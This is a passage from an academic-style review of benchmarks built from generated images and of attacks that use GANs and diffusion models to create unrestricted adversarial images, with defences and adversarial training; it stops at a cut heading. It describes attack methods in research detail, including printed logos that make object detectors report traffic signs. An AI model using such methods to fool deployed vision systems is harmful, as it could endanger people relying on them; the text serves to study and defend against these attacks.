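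ImageNet-D is therefore useful as a collection of failures to study, but its percentages don't measure how often a classifier fails on benches in swimming pools. To measure that, researchers need a sample that they did not choose for its difficulty.

### CNS-Bench

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) built *CNS-Bench* to see how accuracy changes as a condition gets worse, for example from light snow to snow that covers the object. They generated images of 100 ImageNet categories under 14 shifts, which comprise six weather conditions, such as snow and fog, and eight styles, such as cartoon, tattoo and pencil sketch.

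They first brought the generator's images closer to ImageNet's. Stable Diffusion's images of hens, for example, differ from ImageNet's, and that difference alone causes errors. For each category they trained a new "word", a list of numbers that takes the place of a word in the prompt, to make the generator as good as possible at removing noise from ImageNet's photographs of that category. This reduced the FID between the generated images and ImageNet from 33.8 to 27.1 and raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on the generated images from 68% to 74%, before they introduced any changes in weather or style.

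They then trained a "slider" for every pair of category and shift, 1,400 in total. A slider is a small set of extra weights, θ_LoRA, that they multiply by a severity s and add to the generator's own weights θ:

$$\theta^* = \theta + s \cdot \theta_{\mathrm{LoRA}}$$

Training adjusts the slider so that it moves the generator's output for "hen" towards its output for "hen in heavy snow". The benchmark varies the slider's strength, s, from 0, where it has no effect, to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. All six images in a series start from the same noise, and the slider stays off for the first quarter of the denoising, when the layout forms. The hen therefore stays in roughly the same place as the snow increases.

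With such a series, one can record the severity at which a classifier first goes wrong. Dünkel and colleagues call this the failure point:

$$s_{\text{fail}} = \min\{\,S : f(X(S)) \neq c\,\}$$

Here X(S) is the image at severity S, f is the classifier and c is the correct category. If a classifier outputs "hen", the correct category, at severities 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 but "ptarmigan" at 2, its failure point for that series is 2, even if it outputs "hen" again at 2.5.

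A strong slider can also destroy the object, in which case a wrong answer doesn't show a weakness in the classifier. Earlier projects removed such images by using CLIP to score how well each one matched its category name. On images labelled by people, this method removed 90% of those that had lost their category, but also 36% of the good ones. Dünkel and colleagues combined four checks and discarded any image that failed at least two. Two of the checks compare the image with text, and the other two compare its CLIP and DINOv2 features with those of the same image at severity 0. This removed 88% of the bad images and 12% of the good ones.

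The wrongly removed images matter because they tend to be the hard ones. The ResNet-50 seemed to lose less accuracy on images kept by the CLIP filter than on images approved by people. With the combined filter, the drop in accuracy was close to the drop on the human-approved images. In a final check of 300 images, people found three that did not show their category.

Even so, the filter probably made the test easier. It kept only 192,168 of the 420,000 generated images. A ResNet-50 labelled 91% of the kept images correctly at severity 0, compared with the 74% that Dünkel and colleagues measured on unfiltered images. The figures may come from different categories and differently trained networks, so the gap is only a rough indication of the filter's effect. In ImageNet-D, by contrast, selection made the test harder.

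### Results at different severities

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over all 14 shifts.

| Classifier | Severity 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91 | 89 | 85 | 80 | 72 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 93 | 92 | 89 | 85 | 79 |
| DeiT3-Base | 91 | 90 | 88 | 84 | 79 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 87 | 88 | 87 | 86 | 81 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 92 | 92 | 91 | 89 | 86 |

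These losses are far smaller than those on ImageNet-D. There is hardly any loss up to severity 1, partly because the shift is often hard to see. People could clearly identify it in 24% of cases at severity 1 and in 84% at severity 2.5.

The ranking of classifiers changes with the severity of the shift. ConvNeXt-Base is six points ahead of CLIP ViT-B/16 at the lowest severity but two points behind at the highest. Rankings also change within individual shifts. For painting style, a standard vision transformer was more robust than the models it was compared with at low severity but less robust at high severity. A developer who compares classifiers at only one severity, or by a single average, can therefore choose the wrong one for the conditions they care about.

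The strong results of CLIP and DINOv2 should be interpreted with some caution. Dünkel and colleagues used both encoders to filter the images, so an image was more likely to be removed if either encoder could no longer connect it with its category. This would favour classifiers built on the same encoders. The researchers kept ImageNet-trained models out of the filter to avoid this kind of bias, but had no way to avoid it for CLIP and DINOv2.

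Failures accumulate gradually under snow, but under cartoon style many classifiers fail abruptly at around 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may switch to the label "comic book", which is also an ImageNet category. This label counts as an error for a cartoon hen, though many people would consider it reasonable.

To compare architectures, Dünkel and colleagues divided each classifier's total loss of accuracy by that of AlexNet, so a lower ratio means a more robust classifier. Among networks of similar size with the same training data, VMamba, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence, had the lowest ratio (0.574). DeiT3, a transformer with a modern training method, followed at 0.610, then ConvNeXt at 0.686 and ResNet-152 at 0.790. An older transformer came last at 0.926, so the training method seems to matter at least as much as the architecture. Larger networks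 also lost less accuracy, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the networks' higher accuracy on unshifted images.

Researchers have also tested whether classifiers built from generative models are more robust. A diffusion classifier adds noise to an image, has a diffusion model predict that noise once for each possible label, and chooses the label that gives the smallest error. On about 12,000 snow and cartoon images, a diffusion classifier trained on ImageNet lost an average of 10.6 points of accuracy, compared with 7 for an ordinary transformer and 5 for a transformer pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. The gap widened as the snow and cartoon effects grew stronger. The diffusion classifier was also so slow that this small test took around 4,000 GPU hours.

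### Agreement with results on photographs

A generated test is most useful if it predicts how a model will perform on real photographs. CNS-Bench includes one direct comparison, using OOD-CV, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object in unusual conditions, including bad weather. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's training photographs and generated snow, fog and rain images of the same ten categories. The model's accuracy on the generated images stayed at around 95% up to severity 1.5 and then fell, most steeply for fog. Its accuracy on the real photographs was 70.3% for snow, 66.2% for rain and 62.5% for fog, lower than on the generated images at any severity.

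Fog has the worst results in both, but OOD-CV has only 24 fog photographs, of which the classifier got 15 right, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. The difference in accuracy between the generated images and the photographs is too large to be chance. Dünkel and colleagues attribute it to other problems in the photographs, such as noise, low resolution and objects partly out of view. This is plausible, and it supports using sliders to isolate the effect of snow. But outdoors, snow occurs together with blur and half-hidden objects, and anyone who had relied on the generated images would have expected far better results than the classifier achieved on the photographs.

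Some evidence suggests that CNS-Bench's images share useful features with real ones. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on a mixture of these images and ImageNet photographs raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 37.6% on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions from the web. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by two percentage points.

Medical imaging allows a stricter comparison, because hospitals record which scanner took each image. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, trained classifiers to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from one make of scanner and tested them on X-rays from another. They also trained a generative model to redraw an X-ray as if the other scanner had taken it, while largely preserving the patient's anatomy. Across 18 classifiers, the change in performance on redrawn images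 correlated at 0.93 with the change on real images, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Among simple alterations to the images, sharpening had the highest correlation, at 0.30.

The correlation of 0.93 slightly overstates how well the method works. Performance fell in one direction between the two scanners and rose in the other, so a test that predicts both directions correctly will show a high correlation even if it can't distinguish between similar classifiers. Kendall's τ, which compares only the order of results, was 0.49, so about three pairs in four were in the right order. For sharpening, τ was 0.13. On mammograms, the correlation fell to 0.69, and the redrawn images understated the drop in performance on one scanner. The generative model had also trained on images from the target scanners, though without diagnoses, so a hospital could use the method before it has labelled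 images from a new scanner, but it would still need some unlabelled ones.

Simple effects can also predict real results for some conditions. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared results on photographs taken in bad conditions with results on clear photographs altered by computed effects, without a generator. The correlation was 0.867 for snow, although the computed snow looked quite unlike real snow. It was only 0.349 for fog and 0.270 for night, which they simulated by changing the brightness. How realistic an effect looks to people therefore seems to be a poor guide to how well it predicts real results.

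The largest check of this kind concerns face recognition, where privacy law makes real test sets hard to share. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 12 sets of generated faces and seven standard sets of real ones. Each generated set was scored on how closely its ranking of the models matched the ranking from the real sets, from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse). Averaged over four error measures, MorphFace and Vec2Face, both designed for training, scored highest at 0.87, close to the agreement among the real sets. SynMulti-PIE and ControlFace10k, although designed for testing, scored 0.03 and −0.52. Models that did better on real faces therefore tended to do worse on ControlFace10k.

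ControlFace10k fails because its different generated people look too much alike. Every set with a very high FID to real faces ranked the models poorly, but a low FID did not guarantee a good ranking. CemiFace had a lower FID to the real sets than MorphFace but reached only 0.65. Borsukiewicz and colleagues recommend that makers of a new generated test first compare it with real ones, which limits the savings. The 24 models varied widely in quality, and closely matched models would be harder to rank.

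Tests on generated images are least reliable for classifiers that were trained on generated images. Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained the same kind of network on images from different generators and tested each on new images from its own generator. The one trained on Qwen's images scored 97.9%, and the one trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5's images scored 79.6%. On real photographs they scored 9.9% and 45.5%, so choosing by the generated test would have meant picking the worse classifier. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports slightly more encouraging results from experiments on eight kinds of big cat and bear, where errors on generated images indicated roughly how large the errors on photographs would be.

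### Tests of multimodal models in 2025 and 2026

The multimodal models that Zhang and colleagues tested on ImageNet-D date from 2023 and early 2024. More recent tests have moved from unusual backgrounds to content that contradicts the patterns a model has learned. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) presents PriVE-Bench, a set of images edited in this way and questions about them. For example, an image might show a dog with five legs, and the question would be how many legs it has. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the edited images.

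| Model | Existence | Counting | Fashion | Industry | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.7 | 15.1 | 44.3 | 85.1 | 31.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.3 | 19.5 | 42.6 | 67.3 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.4 | 13.0 | 27.3 | 53.6 | 33.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 31.0 | 5.1 | 25.2 | 56.4 | 19.9 |

Most errors were the answers one would expect for an ordinary image. Such answers made up 84.5% of all of GPT-5's responses to the counting questions. The models could generally answer the same questions about the unedited images, so they could interpret the task correctly.

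These scores are more relevant to current systems than those of LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, have since been replaced. The two sets of results can't be used to judge whether models have improved, because the tests differ in both content and selection. Khan and colleagues measured 96.86% on unselected images from late-2025 generators. For simple recognition, that figure is a better guide to current classifiers than ImageNet-D's 12% or Borji's 60% from 2022, though the Khan test had only ten categories.

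Tests of unexpected content depend even more on human checks, because generators have learned the same regularities as the models under test and may draw a dog with four legs when the prompt asks for five. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that only 510 of 936 images that Gemini made or edited to contradict expectations passed, including only 110 of 302 for counting. Some of the rejected images were ambiguous or badly drawn, but the low pass rates are consistent with a generator reverting to familiar content. Changes of colour and shape, which are easier to draw, passed about 90% of the time.

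The same project also had Gemini redraw the ordinary images without changing the correct answer. Since Gemini then generated both the ordinary and the unexpected images, models can't score lower on the unexpected ones just because they are generated. CNS-Bench's severity 0 images provide a similar control, but ImageNet-D has none.

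## Adversarial images made by searching a generator

Zhang and colleagues built ImageNet-D by generating images and keeping the ones that classifiers mislabelled. An attacker can more directly use a classifier's outputs to steer the generator towards images that the classifier mislabels. These images need not resemble any existing photograph, so defences against small pixel changes give little protection.

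### Definition

Song and colleagues defined unrestricted adversarial examples by comparing the classifier with a human judge. Let O be the set of images that look realistic to people, o(x) the label a person gives to image x, and f(x) the classifier's label. The unrestricted adversarial examples are then

$$A_u = \{x \in O : o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

or, in words, all realistic images on which the person and the classifier disagree. Norm-bounded adversarial examples have to meet a longer condition:

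$$A_p = \{x \in O : \exists\, x' \in T,\ \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon,\ f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

Here T is a set of test images. The condition requires x to lie within a distance ε of a test image x' that the classifier labels correctly, and a person must see the same thing in both images. Any image that meets this condition also has o(x) ≠ f(x), so A_p is a subset of A_u. A photograph of a horse with a faint added pattern that makes the classifier answer "deer" belongs to both sets. A newly generated image of a horse that the classifier labels "deer" normally belongs only to A_u. An untouched photograph that the classifier gets wrong also belongs to A_u, because the definition of A_u does not require anyone to have intended the error.

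### How the search works

Song and colleagues used a class-conditional GAN. To make a handwritten 4 that the target classifier reads as a 9, they asked the generator g for a 4, kept its weights fixed and adjusted the latent code z to lower a loss with three parts:

$$L = L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$$

$$L_0 = -\log f(y_{\text{target}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}}))$$

$$L_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\{|z_i - z_i^0| - \varepsilon,\ 0\}$$

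$$L_2 = -\log c(y_{\text{source}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}}))$$

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the parts. L₀ rewards fooling the target by falling from 4.6 to 0.1 as the target's probability for "9" rises from 0.01 to 0.9.

L₁ keeps the code near a random starting code z⁰. Each of the code's m numbers can change by up to ε without adding to the loss, and any change beyond that adds to it. If ε is 0.1, changing one number by 0.08 adds nothing to the sum, while changing it by 0.25 adds 0.15. Without L₁, searches from different starting codes might all end at the same image.

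L₂ is meant to keep the picture a 4. It uses a second classifier, c, trained along with the GAN, and penalises images that c no longer classifies as a 4. Song and colleagues hoped that c and the target classifier would make different mistakes. But c can be wrong too, so they still needed people to check the images.

### The test against certified defences

Song and colleagues ran their main test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. One classifier they attacked had a certified defence, which gives a mathematical proof for each image it covers that small enough changes cannot alter the label. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and changes of at most 0.1 per pixel, the defence covered 94.2% of the test images, so an attack within that limit could succeed on at most 5.8%.

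Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each digit, all of which the classifier got wrong, and had five online workers label each one. The workers could also answer that an image showed no proper digit. The majority label matched the intended digit for 88.8% of the images, which they report as the attack's success rate. The rate was lowest for the digit 1, at 57.3%. On real MNIST digits, the majority label was right 99.6% of the time. Against a second certified defence, with a bound of 35%, the attack's success rate was 86.6%.

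The 5.8% bound is a share of the MNIST test images, whereas the 88.8% success rate is a share of generated images that had already fooled the classifier. So the result does not mean that the classifier misreads 88.8% of generated digits.

The test also does not refute the certificate, as Song and colleagues point out. The proof for a given 4 covers only images that differ from it by at most 0.1 at every pixel, so it does not cover a newly generated 4 with a different slant and thickness. The test does show that a certificate for small changes is little help in predicting errors on other images of the same digit.

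Adversarially trained classifiers, which are trained to resist small perturbations, did no better. When Song and colleagues chose the wrong label in advance, their attack succeeded 84% to 91% of the time on MNIST, photographs of house numbers and photographs of faces. The images were much less effective on classifiers that the search had not used. Five other MNIST classifiers misclassified 5% to 23% of the human-checked digits, or 15% to 37% when the attack also added a small amount of noise.

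### Retraining the generator

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, changed the generator's weights instead of searching separately for each image. They further trained an existing GAN with an added reward for images that the target mislabelled. When they trained from scratch, the gradients for realism and for fooling the target came to point in nearly opposite directions. They reduced this conflict by starting from a GAN that already produced realistic images, cutting the reward once the target misclassified an image strongly enough, and using only the realism loss on some training steps.

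On MNIST, people saw the intended digit in 80% of the images that fooled a certified classifier. Dunn and colleagues also chose ten of their images that resembled real digits and measured their distance from the training set. The closest match differed by 0.838 at some pixel, above the certified limit of 0.1.

The same method worked on ImageNet, but image quality fell sharply. When any wrong label counted as success, the target classifier mislabelled a large GAN's images more than 99% of the time after 40 training steps. When Dunn and colleagues aimed for a particular wrong label, the generator's Inception Score typically fell from 70 to 12. This score uses a classifier to measure how recognisable and varied a set of images is, with higher scores being better.

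### Guiding a diffusion model

Diffusion models build an image over many steps, so an attacker can make a small adjustment at each one. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, left the model's weights alone and added a push towards a wrong label y_a after each denoising step:

$$x^*_{t-1} = x_{t-1} + \sigma_t^2\, s\, \nabla \log p_f(y_a \mid x_{t-1})$$

Here x_{t−1} is the partly denoised image, p_f is the probability the target assigns to the wrong label, s scales the push and σ_t² is the variance of the noise at that step. Later denoising steps can repair some of the visible damage. Dai and colleagues also used the target's output for the finished image to adjust the starting noise, then generated the image again.

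The attack fooled a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet in 99.8% of attempts. FID rose from 12.3 for the diffusion model's normal images to 16.2, compared with a rise from 19.3 to 25.4 for a similar attack using a GAN. Both increases are about 31%, so by this measure the diffusion attack's advantage comes from starting with a better generator. The Inception Score fell much less for the diffusion model (10%, against 48% for the GAN), but Dai and colleagues note that this score also depends on how well the attack transfers to other classifiers.

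The original attack transferred weakly to three classifiers it had not used, which mislabelled 15% to 21% of its images. A version that accepted any wrong label raised this to 36% to 52%, but its FID was 22.8. A fourth classifier, BEiT, mislabelled 79% of the original attack's images, but it also mislabelled 45% of those from AutoAttack, so it may have had trouble with this generator's images generally.

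Collins, French and colleagues (2025) argue in *NatADiff* that this kind of guidance often produces just an ordinary small perturbation. The nearest image that fools the target usually differs from a normal one only by a faint pattern, and the guidance produces that pattern. In their examples, images generated with and without the guidance look almost the same.

Their own method tries to put misleading content into the picture. It averages the target's predictions over altered copies of the image, so that faint patterns tend to cancel out. It also steers the diffusion model towards a mixture of the two classes. With a burger as the true class and a banana as the wrong one, the noise estimate before the push from the target is

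$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon + \omega(1-\mu)\,v_{\text{burger}} + \mu\rho\,v_{\text{banana and burger}}$$

where ε is the estimate without a prompt, each v is the change that a prompt makes to it, and ω and ρ set the strength of the prompts. If μ is 0, only the burger prompt counts. Raising μ adds features of the banana, such as its shape or colour. The method also adds noise back at some steps and removes it again, which gives the diffusion model a chance to repair a distorted image.

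The table gives Collins and colleagues' results for attacks built with ResNet-50. "Similar label" means they chose a wrong label close in meaning to the right one. ImageNet-A is a collection of real photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

| Images | Errors by ResNet-50 | Average errors by eight other classifiers | FID to ImageNet | FID to ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 5.3% | 5.7% | 58.0 | 94.7 |
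| AutoAttack | 100% | 8.2% | – | – |
| AdvDiff-style guidance, random label | 99.6% | 31.4% | 48.9 | 92.4 |
| AdvDiff-style guidance, similar label | 99.9% | 38.9% | 50.2 | 92.7 |
| NatADiff, random label | 96.9% | 51.8% | 66.5 | 77.3 |
| NatADiff, similar label | 99.3% | 64.3% | 51.4 | 95.9 |

NatADiff transfers far better than the other methods, but the table only partly supports Collins and colleagues' claim that its images resemble natural errors. Its images are closer to ImageNet-A than those from AdvDiff-style guidance when it uses random labels, but slightly further away when it uses similar labels, which is the version that transfers best. Similar labels can also make the errors less serious, such as confusing one breed of dog with another.

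The transfer rates probably include mistakes that have little to do with the attack. In a trial of 50 images, Collins and colleagues used guidance so weak that it fooled its target, a large vision transformer called ViT-H, only 30% of the time. The eight other classifiers mislabelled 24% to 34% of the same images. The diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, may have generated some objects incorrectly or produced the wrong object for the category name. A fair baseline would be the error rate on images generated without an attack, which is likely to be well above the 5.7% for photographs.

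Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, use much the same push as AdvDiff but can also copy content from a reference photograph. They compute a map m of the regions that matter most to the target's decision, then blend the photograph into those regions at every step:

$$x_{t-1} = \tilde{x}_{t-1} \odot (1 - m) + x^{\text{ref}}_{t-1} \odot m$$

Here x̃ is the image after the push, x^ref is the photograph with a matching amount of noise, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The photograph replaces the generated image where m is 1 and has no effect where m is 0. This lets an attacker imitate a particular picture.

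ScoreAdv fooled ResNet-50 97.6% of the time. It fooled nine other classifiers 51.2% of the time on average, slightly more than AdvDiff's 49.7% in the same comparison. In Huang and Tang's comparison of image quality, which did not include AdvDiff, ScoreAdv had the lowest FID of eight attacks, at 44.9. An earlier diffusion attack was just behind at 45.4.

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. AdvDiff-style attacks that aimed at a chosen label and used ResNet-50 succeeded against Inception-v3 14.9% of the time in Dai and colleagues' test, 35.0% in Collins and colleagues' and 47.2% in Huang and Tang's. The three groups used different diffusion models and settings.

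### False alarms in object detectors

A generated image can also make an object detector report something that isn't there. In *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020) used a GAN that generates company logos to search for ones that object detectors would report as traffic signs. An attacker could put such a logo on a van or a billboard without attracting much attention.

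The search raises the object detector's confidence that some region of the scene contains a chosen type of sign. A second term keeps the latent code similar to the random codes on which the GAN was trained. If the numbers in the code have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is

$$\log\frac{1}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + \mu^2}{2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

which is 0 for a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and about 0.81 if the standard deviation doubles. Without this term the logos looked visibly artificial. It checks only the average and the spread, though, so an unusual code can still pass.

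The search succeeded in 67% and 76% of runs against two Faster R-CNN object detectors, but in only 5% against SSD MobileNet, a faster but less accurate detector. Between 17% and 64% of the logos also worked on a detector that the search had not used. The rates were highest between the two Faster R-CNN detectors.

Kotuliak and colleagues then printed nine logos on ordinary paper and photographed each from six positions. The two Faster R-CNN models reported a sign in 34 of the 36 photographs of logos made to fool them, with at least 84% confidence. None of the three object detectors reported a sign in photographs of two ordinary logos. This is good evidence that the effect persists after printing and from different angles, though two logos are a small control group. Kotuliak and colleagues themselves judged that the logos looked natural.

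### Whether the image still shows its class

The search can lower L₀ by finding a 4 that the classifier labels as a 9, or by making the generator produce an actual 9. Without human checks, the second outcome also counts as a success.

In human checks, people did not see the intended digit in 11% of Song and colleagues' images and 20% of Dunn and colleagues'. Before Dunn and colleagues retrained their GAN, it rarely fooled the classifier, and 34% of the images that fooled it failed the human check. Retraining therefore increased both the number of real classifier errors and their share of the images that fooled the classifier.

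Collins and colleagues showed 22 people 60 NatADiff images each and asked whether each image contained the true class, the wrong class or neither. Participants chose the true class in 91% of cases, the wrong class in 7% and neither in 2%. If the other 9% had all been counted as successful attacks, excluding them would lower the average transfer rate for similar labels from 64% to about 55%, which is still high.

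But the study used only 148 easily recognised ImageNet categories, because untrained people are poor at telling dog breeds apart. The attack covered ImageNet's full range of categories, and switches between similar breeds are the hardest for people to notice. The three answer options also did not include "both". As μ rises, some NatADiff images show two separate objects, such as a burger next to a banana, and others turn entirely into the wrong class. If a picture shows both objects, "banana" is only a minor mistake. Collins and colleagues kept μ at 0.2 because they did not see these problems at that level.

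### Whether people find the images natural

Song and colleagues also paired adversarial images with real digits and asked people to pick out the generated or altered one. People picked the generated image 77% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also tested images altered by projected gradient descent, allowing larger changes until these images fooled the certified classifiers about as often as the generated ones did. People spotted the altered images more often, 88% to 93% of the time.

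In Dunn and colleagues' test, people found the one generated digit among ten images about half the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Some of their success is due to the GAN rather than the attack, since people can often recognise the GAN's normal images too. Dunn and colleagues found that retraining the GAN roughly preserved its realism on MNIST.

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study of attacks that edit existing photographs. They tested three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models, all aimed at an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Participants first had to pass a test for colour blindness and show that they could recognise edited pictures. Each then rated 50 untouched photographs and 50 adversarial images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six further images served as attention checks. Participants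 saw random selections, so they did not normally compare an edited photograph with its original.

A study that finds no significant difference between the ratings of real and edited images may simply have had too few participants to detect one. Fazlija and colleagues therefore required positive evidence that the average ratings were within 0.2 points of each other. None of the six attacks met this standard in their study, which collected 34,600 ratings from 346 participants. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they tried as a cheap first check, also consistently flagged the images from four of the six attacks.

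This is strong evidence against calling these attacks imperceptible, but it doesn't mean people notice every edited image. The participants were looking for edits, which most people don't do when they see a picture online. Fooling the robust target also required larger changes than fooling an undefended classifier would. The study did not cover images generated from scratch, which have no original to compare with, so it does not establish how natural AdvDiff or NatADiff images look.

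The importance of naturalness depends on how strictly one defines success. Dunn and colleagues count any recognisable image as a success, even an unrealistic one. Fazlija and colleagues also require that people rate it about as real as an untouched photograph. Dunn and colleagues' standard is closer to what an attacker needs when nobody supervises the system. If a person reviews the images, an odd-looking one may fail even though it fools the classifier. Attackers can discard their worst images, so the average quality understates what a patient attacker could achieve.

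### Defences and access

Defences against small perturbations work much less well on images whose content is misleading. Collins and colleagues averaged ResNet-50's predictions over cropped, rotated and greyscale copies of each image. This reduced the success rate of projected gradient descent from 99.4% to 14.5%, and the success rate of AdvDiff-style guidance with random labels from 99.6% to 35.2%. The success rate of NatADiff with similar labels fell only from 99.3% to 96.6%. The 35.2% for AdvDiff-style guidance with random labels is close to the 31.4% error rate of classifiers that the attack had never used, which supports their argument that this guidance relies on a faint pattern.

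Purification, which uses a diffusion model to add noise to an image and remove it again, helped more. It reduced NatADiff's success rate on ResNet-50 to 71.3% and AutoAttack's to 23.5%. On the eight other classifiers, NatADiff's average success rate fell only from 64% to 59%. Purification also damages some images. ResNet-152 mislabelled 5% of the projected gradient descent images before purification and 20% afterwards.

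Training on the attack's images did not stop Dunn and colleagues' method. In each round they added 80,000 adversarial digits to the training set and trained the classifier until it labelled almost all of them correctly. They then retrained the GAN against the improved classifier, and it again fooled the classifier more than 80% of the time, even after 30 rounds. The digits came from MNIST, a very simple dataset, but there is no obvious reason why repeated training would eliminate a classifier's mistakes sooner on photographs. A service could also use a detector to reject generated images, though an attacker could then search for images that fool both the detector and the classifier.

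All of these attacks need gradients, so an attacker without the target's weights must make images using a surrogate model and rely on them transferring to the target. Of the classifiers Collins and colleagues tested, ViT-H was the hardest to fool with images made using ResNet-50, but it still mislabelled 45% of the NatADiff images with similar labels. The newest classifiers tested by either Collins and colleagues or Huang and Tang date from 2022, so these rates may not hold for current systems. NatADiff takes about 103 seconds per image on one graphics card, while AutoAttack takes less than a second. NatADiff is therefore slow for building a large benchmark but fast enough for someone who needs a single picture.

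The attacker must also be free to choose the picture, as with a logo on a van, where any image of the right kind will do. Someone who wants a classifier to misread a particular photograph of a horse gains little from a newly generated image of a different horse, and would need an editing attack or a reference photograph, as in ScoreAdv.

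## Training classifiers on generated images

Dunn and colleagues trained a classifier on images from their own attack, but this did not make it more robust. Training on attacked images works much better against norm-bounded perturbations, and its best results on CIFAR-10 now depend on using generated images as extra material for the attack to alter. In ordinary training, where no images are attacked, classifiers do worse when trained on generated images than on photographs, although a mixture of the two can work as well as photographs alone.

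### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image. Bartoldson and colleagues write the goal as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

Here x is an image, y its label, δ the perturbation, f_θ the classifier with weights θ, and L the cross-entropy loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent, the attack described in the background section. In symbols, each step is

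$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}\left(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),\, y)\right)\right)$$

Here α is the step size, sign keeps only the direction of each slope, and proj enforces the limit. For each batch of images, the procedure takes ten steps with the weights fixed, then updates the weights using the attacked images. Because this update changes the network slightly, the attack starts again for the next batch.

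Most of the work described here uses a variant of adversarial training called TRADES. Its loss adds the ordinary loss on the unaltered image to β times the difference between the classifier's outputs on the unaltered and attacked versions. A higher β usually raises robust accuracy and lowers ordinary accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues set β to 5 and measured compute in forward passes, meaning single runs of the network on an image. An ordinary training step takes about as much compute as three forward passes. A TRADES step takes roughly nine times as much, with about 21 passes for the attack and about six for the rest.

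Adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images starts to fall during training even though the training loss keeps falling and ordinary accuracy holds steady. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training photographs per category, and a large network can learn to resist attacks on those photographs without learning features that hold up on others. Developers can limit the damage by setting some photographs aside and keeping the version of the network that best resists attacks on them, but the network still has too few photographs to train on.

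### Generated images as extra training data

In 2021, researchers usually improved robustness by adding photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) instead added images from generators trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. With 100 million generated images, they reached a robust accuracy of 66.10%. For the same architecture, RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists earlier results of 57.14% with the CIFAR-10 photographs alone and 65.87% with extra photographs. Generated images therefore closed the gap in robust accuracy, though ordinary accuracy was lower than with the extra photographs (88.7% against 91.1%).

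This result is surprising because the generators had learned from the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier and could not add facts about horses that those photographs lacked. But they could generate a vast number of plausible horses that differ from the training ones, too many for the classifier to memorise. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Rebuffi and colleagues similarly argue that generated samples fill in the space of images more densely. Realism can't be the whole explanation, because Gowal and colleagues found that even unrealistic images, drawn at random from Gaussian distributions, improved robustness.

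Better generators then made each image more useful. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang and colleagues used EDM, a newer diffusion model with an FID of 1.82 on CIFAR-10. The table compares results, in per cent, for WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network with 28 layers, each ten times the standard width.

| Work | Generated images | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
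|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | 1 million | 87.33 | 60.73 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million | 87.50 | 63.38 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 1 million | 91.12 | 63.35 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 20 million | 92.44 | 67.31 |

Training on one million images from the newer generator raised robust accuracy as much as training on 100 million from 2021, and it raised ordinary accuracy more. The training recipes may have differed in other ways, so the generator may not account for the whole gain. With 50 million images and a larger network, WideResNet-70-16, Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% robust accuracy.

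### A scaling law that includes image quality

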